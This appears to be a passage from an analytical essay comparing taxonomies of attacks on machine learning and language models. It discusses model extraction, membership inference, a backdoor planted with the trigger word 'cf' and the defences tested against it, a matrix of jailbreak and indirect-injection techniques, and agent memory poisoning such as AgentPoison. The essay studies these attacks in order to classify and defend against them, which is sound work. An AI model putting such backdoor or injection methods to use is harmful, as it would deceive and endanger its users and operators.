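| Model extraction | Settled: deployment, because the attacker queries a finished model | Settled: none, because the attacker changes nothing | Settled: none, because nothing is waiting to take effect | Disputed: privacy, confidentiality or security | Settled: the model's owner | Settled: sending queries and reading answers | Multiple: a cheap copy or a later attack |
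| Membership inference | Settled: deployment, unless the attacker also tampers with training | Settled: none, because the attacker changes nothing | Settled: none, because nothing is waiting to take effect | Disputed: "privacy" and "confidentiality" have competing definitions | Multiple: the person in the record or the developer | Multiple: one query, many queries or access to the model's internals | Multiple: exposing a patient or gathering evidence for a lawsuit |

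Fourteen cells are settled, 21 have multiple values, and seven are disputed. All seven disputes are about the stage or the property violated, two of the main axes in the NIST taxonomy. Activation condition has the most settled cells, five of six, but two of those five are "none" and the backdoor's value follows from the definition of a backdoor.

Describing a particular case settles most of the "multiple" cells. In the road sign backdoor, the attacker inserts the change through the training data, needs control of training, and relies on somebody sticking a note on a sign. Some cases keep several values; for example, exposing a hospital's scan can harm both the patient and the hospital. Learning more about a case doesn't settle the disputed cells, because the disagreement is about definitions.

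### Where careful people disagree

Papers agree least on where to place attacks along the property axis. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, puts model extraction under privacy, with membership inference. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), a software library for testing attacks and defences, puts it under security, with evasion and poisoning. Both papers describe extraction in much the same way.

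Definitions of an integrity attack can be opposites. Barreno and colleagues associate integrity violations with false negatives, such as spam in the inbox, whereas *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) defines an integrity attack as one that aims for false positives. The difference may come from which answer counts as "positive". For a spam filter it is "spam", but for a system that recognises employees' faces it could be "let this person in", so an intruder would want a false positive.

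Papers also use the same words differently on other axes. *FRAME* calls sponge attacks exploratory because they leave the model unchanged. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) uses "exploratory" only for attacks that extract information, so it classes sponge attacks as exploitative. Ennaji and colleagues have an axis called "purpose" that records only whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. Merging their records with a list of attackers' final aims would put "untargeted" and "fraud" in the same column.

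Publishing the definitions with the records would remove many of these disagreements. It wouldn't help where "purpose" means the attacker's final aim, because investigators who share that definition may still guess differently about what an unknown attacker wanted.

### Same value, different defence

The property axis also fails the defence test. *ML-Doctor* (2021) compared four attacks that extract information from models, including membership inference and model stealing. It found that distillation, a training method, protected some models against membership inference but not against the other three attacks.

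A defence against one privacy attack may make another easier. In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) reviewed how defences against one risk affect others. They suggest that many of these side effects come from overfitting and from memorising individual records. An overfitted model leaks more about which records were in its training data, but it is harder to copy well because its answers to new inputs are less accurate. A developer who reduces overfitting to protect people in the training data could therefore make the model easier to copy. NIST classifies both attacks, membership inference and model extraction, as privacy compromises.

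Defences also work across categories. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model while training it to classify short texts. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf", which they inserted into some of the 67,349 training examples. They then tried two defences, ONION and differential privacy. ONION uses another language model to find out-of-place words and deletes them from both the training data and later inputs. Differential privacy is a defence against attacks such as membership inference.

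| Poisoned records | Attack success, no defence | With ONION | With differential privacy (*ε* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17–19% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98–99% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 673 | nearly 100% | 8.1% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 8.3% | 98.6% |

A privacy defence almost eliminated an integrity attack that used 67 poisoned records, but had almost no effect when the attack used 3,367. The defence limits each record's influence, which does little against thousands of records that all train the model towards the same behaviour. It also reduced accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, compared with roughly two for ONION.

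All four rows of that table would have the same entries on all seven axes, yet differential privacy stopped more attacks than ONION with 6 or 67 poisoned records and fewer with 673 or 3,367. Each attack's entry should therefore also include the number of poisoned records. ONION's results hardly vary with that number because it removes the trigger. It would probably do much less against a date or an ordinary technical term used as a trigger, because neither looks out of place, so "the trigger appears" is too vague a value for choosing a defence.

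| Axis | Do people agree? | Do attacks with the same value share a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Single stage | on four of the six attacks | rarely |
| Insertion point | yes, once they know the case | often, but the amount of poison matters |
| Activation condition | yes, once they know the case | only if the record describes the trigger |
| Property violated | no | no |
| Party harmed | mostly, if they can list several parties | no, but it shows who needs a warning |
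| Capability required | yes, for one version of an attack | often, if the owner can take the capability away |
| Attacker's purpose | only if someone discovers it | sometimes |

The value "deployment" shows how an axis can pass the agreement test and fail the defence test. Most people would agree that poisoned memory, sponge examples, model extraction and membership inference happen in deployment, but they need different defences. An operator would record where memory entries came from to stop poisoned memory, cap computation to stop sponge examples, and release less detailed answers to slow model extraction. The strongest guarantee against membership inference is differential privacy, which a developer has to apply in training. If a company assigned all "deployment attacks" to the team running the finished model, that team could not apply it.

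### How quickly combinations multiply

A common remedy for attacks that straddle categories is to replace the single tree of categories with several independent axes. In a tree, each attack belongs on one branch, so an attack that fits two branches needs two entries or a rule for choosing between them. With independent axes, a person classifies the attack on each axis separately and doesn't have to decide which axis comes first.

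The number of possible combinations grows quickly. If *n* axes have *k*<sub>1</sub>, *k*<sub>2</sub>, …, *k*<sub>*n*</sub> values and each attack gets one value per axis, the number of combinations is

*N* = *k*<sub>1</sub> × *k*<sub>2</sub> × … × *k*<sub>*n*</sub>

If an attack can have one or more values on an axis with *k* values, that axis contributes 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 possibilities instead of *k*. The table shows the results for six of the seven axes, leaving out the single stage and using plausible numbers of values. In the last column, an attack can have several values for property, party and capability.

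| Axis added | Number of values | Combinations with one value per axis | Combinations with several values allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion point | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Activation condition | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Property violated | 5 | 140 | 868 |
| Party harmed | 4 | 560 | 13,020 |
| Capability required | 6 | 3,360 | 820,260 |
| Attacker's purpose | 5 | 16,800 | 4,101,300 |

These totals include impossible combinations, such as an attack that changes nothing but waits for a trigger. They also make filling in a record look harder than it is, since it only requires answering six questions with 31 options between them. A tree with the same detail would need up to 16,800 end points. Counting, testing or ranking every combination is difficult because most will have no recorded attacks.

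Software security has already faced this problem in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw using answers to separate questions about it. Version 4 allows about 15 million combinations of answers. According to CISO2CISO's copy of the *CVSS v4.0 user guide* (2023), the system's designers grouped these into 270 sets, had experts compare an example from each, and used the comparisons to order the sets by severity. CERT/CC's *cvss v4* explains that a flaw's places in six smaller groupings together determine its set, called a MacroVector.

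Taxonomies of attacks on machine learning could group combinations of answers in the same way, but the groups would suit only one use. Two attacks of equal severity may need different defences, so a company should keep the original answers as well as the group.

### A matrix of attacks on language models

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, limited the number of combinations by using only two axes. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers published since 2023. They then merged these into 2,521 groups because papers often use different names for the same attack. The well-known method GCG appeared under 29 names.

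They then matched the groups to a list of 507 narrow categories, called leaves, and dropped 161 groups that were not attacks or were out of scope. Each leaf has one target (what the attacker achieves) and one technique. Each number in the matrix is a count of leaves.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
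| Getting harmful output | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 |
| Making the system take actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Disrupting service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Iyer and colleagues define each technique by the defence that would stop it. Obfuscation, for instance, covers attacks that would fail if the model could decode every disguised text, and indirect injection covers attacks that would fail if the model could perfectly separate its users' instructions from outside data. The technique axis therefore passes the defence test by design, but the target axis fails it because attacks that produce harmful output appear under five techniques and so need five defences.

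The order is reversed on the agreement test, where target scores higher than technique. Two experts separately classified 115 attacks and chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. They disagreed about the target in seven cases and about the technique alone in nine. That puts agreement at 94% for target and between 86% and 92% for technique, depending on how many of the seven target disagreements also involved technique. When Iyer and colleagues had a second language model reclassify 200 attacks, its labels matched the first model's for 94.5% of targets and between 80.5% and 86% of techniques.

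Part of this gap is due to chance, because three quarters of the leaves share one target and guesses would often match. If the 200 attacks had been distributed like the 507 leaves, the models' κ would be about 0.87 for the target and 0.76–0.82 for the technique. These figures are rough because the real sample had a different mix, but the technique axis, which is more useful for defence, does seem harder for both people and models to apply.

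Five of the 24 cells are empty. Iyer and colleagues attribute three to gaps in the papers and say that the other two would require an attacker to get past two defences at once. But a cell can also be empty because the attack was filed elsewhere. The corpus includes altered videos that make a model write over 200 times as many tokens. These would fit the empty cell for "disrupting service" by cross-modal means, but they were filed in neighbouring cells. The cell for stealing information by indirect injection is also empty, yet Iyer and colleagues list two benchmarks that test it, one of which, InjecAgent, has 544 such test cases.

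For example, the email that gets an agent to send invoices to a stranger both makes the agent take an action and steals information. Iyer and colleagues have a rule for separating harmful output from harmful actions, but they wrote it for the first two targets. One disagreement among their experts was about whether extracting documents from a retrieval system counts as hijacking or theft.

At the other extreme, 60 leaves are catch-alls that each contain at least ten different techniques. The largest, for altered images, contains 126. Iyer and colleagues suggest splitting it into four. This would help readers find similar attacks without changing the matrix, since all four parts would go in the same cell.

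Even with only 24 cells, measured coverage depends on whether one counts cells or leaves. The three main benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues examined cover six cells, or 25%, but those cells contain about 80% of the leaves, because most research is about getting harmful output. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure, arguing that a category may have few leaves only because researchers have neglected it. That is a good reason to look for missing tests, but counting cells gives a cell with one leaf the same weight as a cell with 125.

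The matrix also leaves out several of the hardest cases. Iyer and colleagues found 414 types of attack on training but excluded them, so the agreement figures don't cover backdoors or poisoning that leaks data. The researchers do include attacks on agents' memory, citing both AgentPoison and MINJA as examples of prompt injection. This settles the label only within their scheme, because the driving records that AgentPoison plants contain no instruction.

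### Separating attacks from their effects

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes eleven types of attack and eleven impacts, and links each attack to the impacts it can have instead of placing it in a grid. Data poisoning, for example, is linked to wrong behaviour and to leaked training data. The guide also marks impacts that can help with a later attack, so a leaked model can be both damage from one attack and preparation for another.

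This handles several straddling cases better than a single objective does. Poisoning that leaks data needs no category of its own, and nobody has to classify extraction as either theft or preparation. The number of links also grows only as researchers demonstrate new effects, while a grid starts with a cell for every combination.

The links are only useful if they are complete in both directions. Kiribuchi and colleagues' main table links leaked training data to model poisoning, data poisoning and adversarial fine-tuning, as well as to membership inference and related attacks. But their table for looking up attacks by impact links it only to the group that includes membership inference, so an investigator who started from the leak could miss the poisoning.

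Kiribuchi and colleagues say they classify attacks by technical method, but they don't fully separate method from impact. An adversarial example and a sponge example are both specially built inputs to a finished model, but they are put in different categories based on impact, because the first misleads the model while the second exhausts its resources. Kiribuchi and colleagues also distinguish model extraction from legitimate distillation by "intent and legitimacy", which brings purpose and permission back into the definition of the attack. They accept some of this inconsistency to keep familiar names, which probably helps readers looking up a term like "sponge example".

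### What extra axes cost

With seven axes, each coder would have to make 1,988 entries to classify the 284 attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues identified. Coders would also agree less often on an attack's complete record. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each axis, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all seven only 48% of the time (0.9<sup>7</sup>). Counts of whole combinations would then be unreliable, though counts on any one axis would be as reliable as before.

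An organisation can limit the effort of recording attacks by requiring only the axes it needs. A team choosing defences needs the insertion point, activation condition and capability, while a team deciding whom to notify needs the party harmed. This makes the teams' records harder to compare, so both would need to require at least one of the same axes. The insertion point is a good candidate because people can usually agree on it and it suggests where to put a defence.

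Capability is harder to record for a type of attack than for a particular case. Kiribuchi and colleagues list three capabilities for different versions of membership inference: submitting an input, sending a massive number of queries, and seeing the model's internal information. They list a massive number of queries for model extraction, but extracting the lender's model took only three. The entry should describe the version that someone used or tested and give the number of queries if known. A general list of attack types can give a range.

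An attacker's purpose often leaves no evidence, but an attack's role in a sequence sometimes does. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) treats one attack as primary and uses another to support it. If logs show that someone copied a fraud detector and then got a carefully altered payment past it, an investigator can record the copying as support without knowing why the person wanted the money. But if the attacker has so far only studied the copy in private, the logs contain only the copying, and the investigator should record its role as unknown.

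The most persistent objection is that no level of description is neutral. An attacker who slows down the model in a car can cause a collision even though the model's answers are correct. Requiring everyone to describe the model would make records consistent but hide the collision, while requiring everyone to describe the car would hide the delay that engineers have to fix. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge something similar about their own axes, calling them "design choices, not natural kinds".

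Naming the level in each record lets other people see which level someone chose, though it doesn't make the choice neutral. If using two levels leads to different answers, the record can include both.
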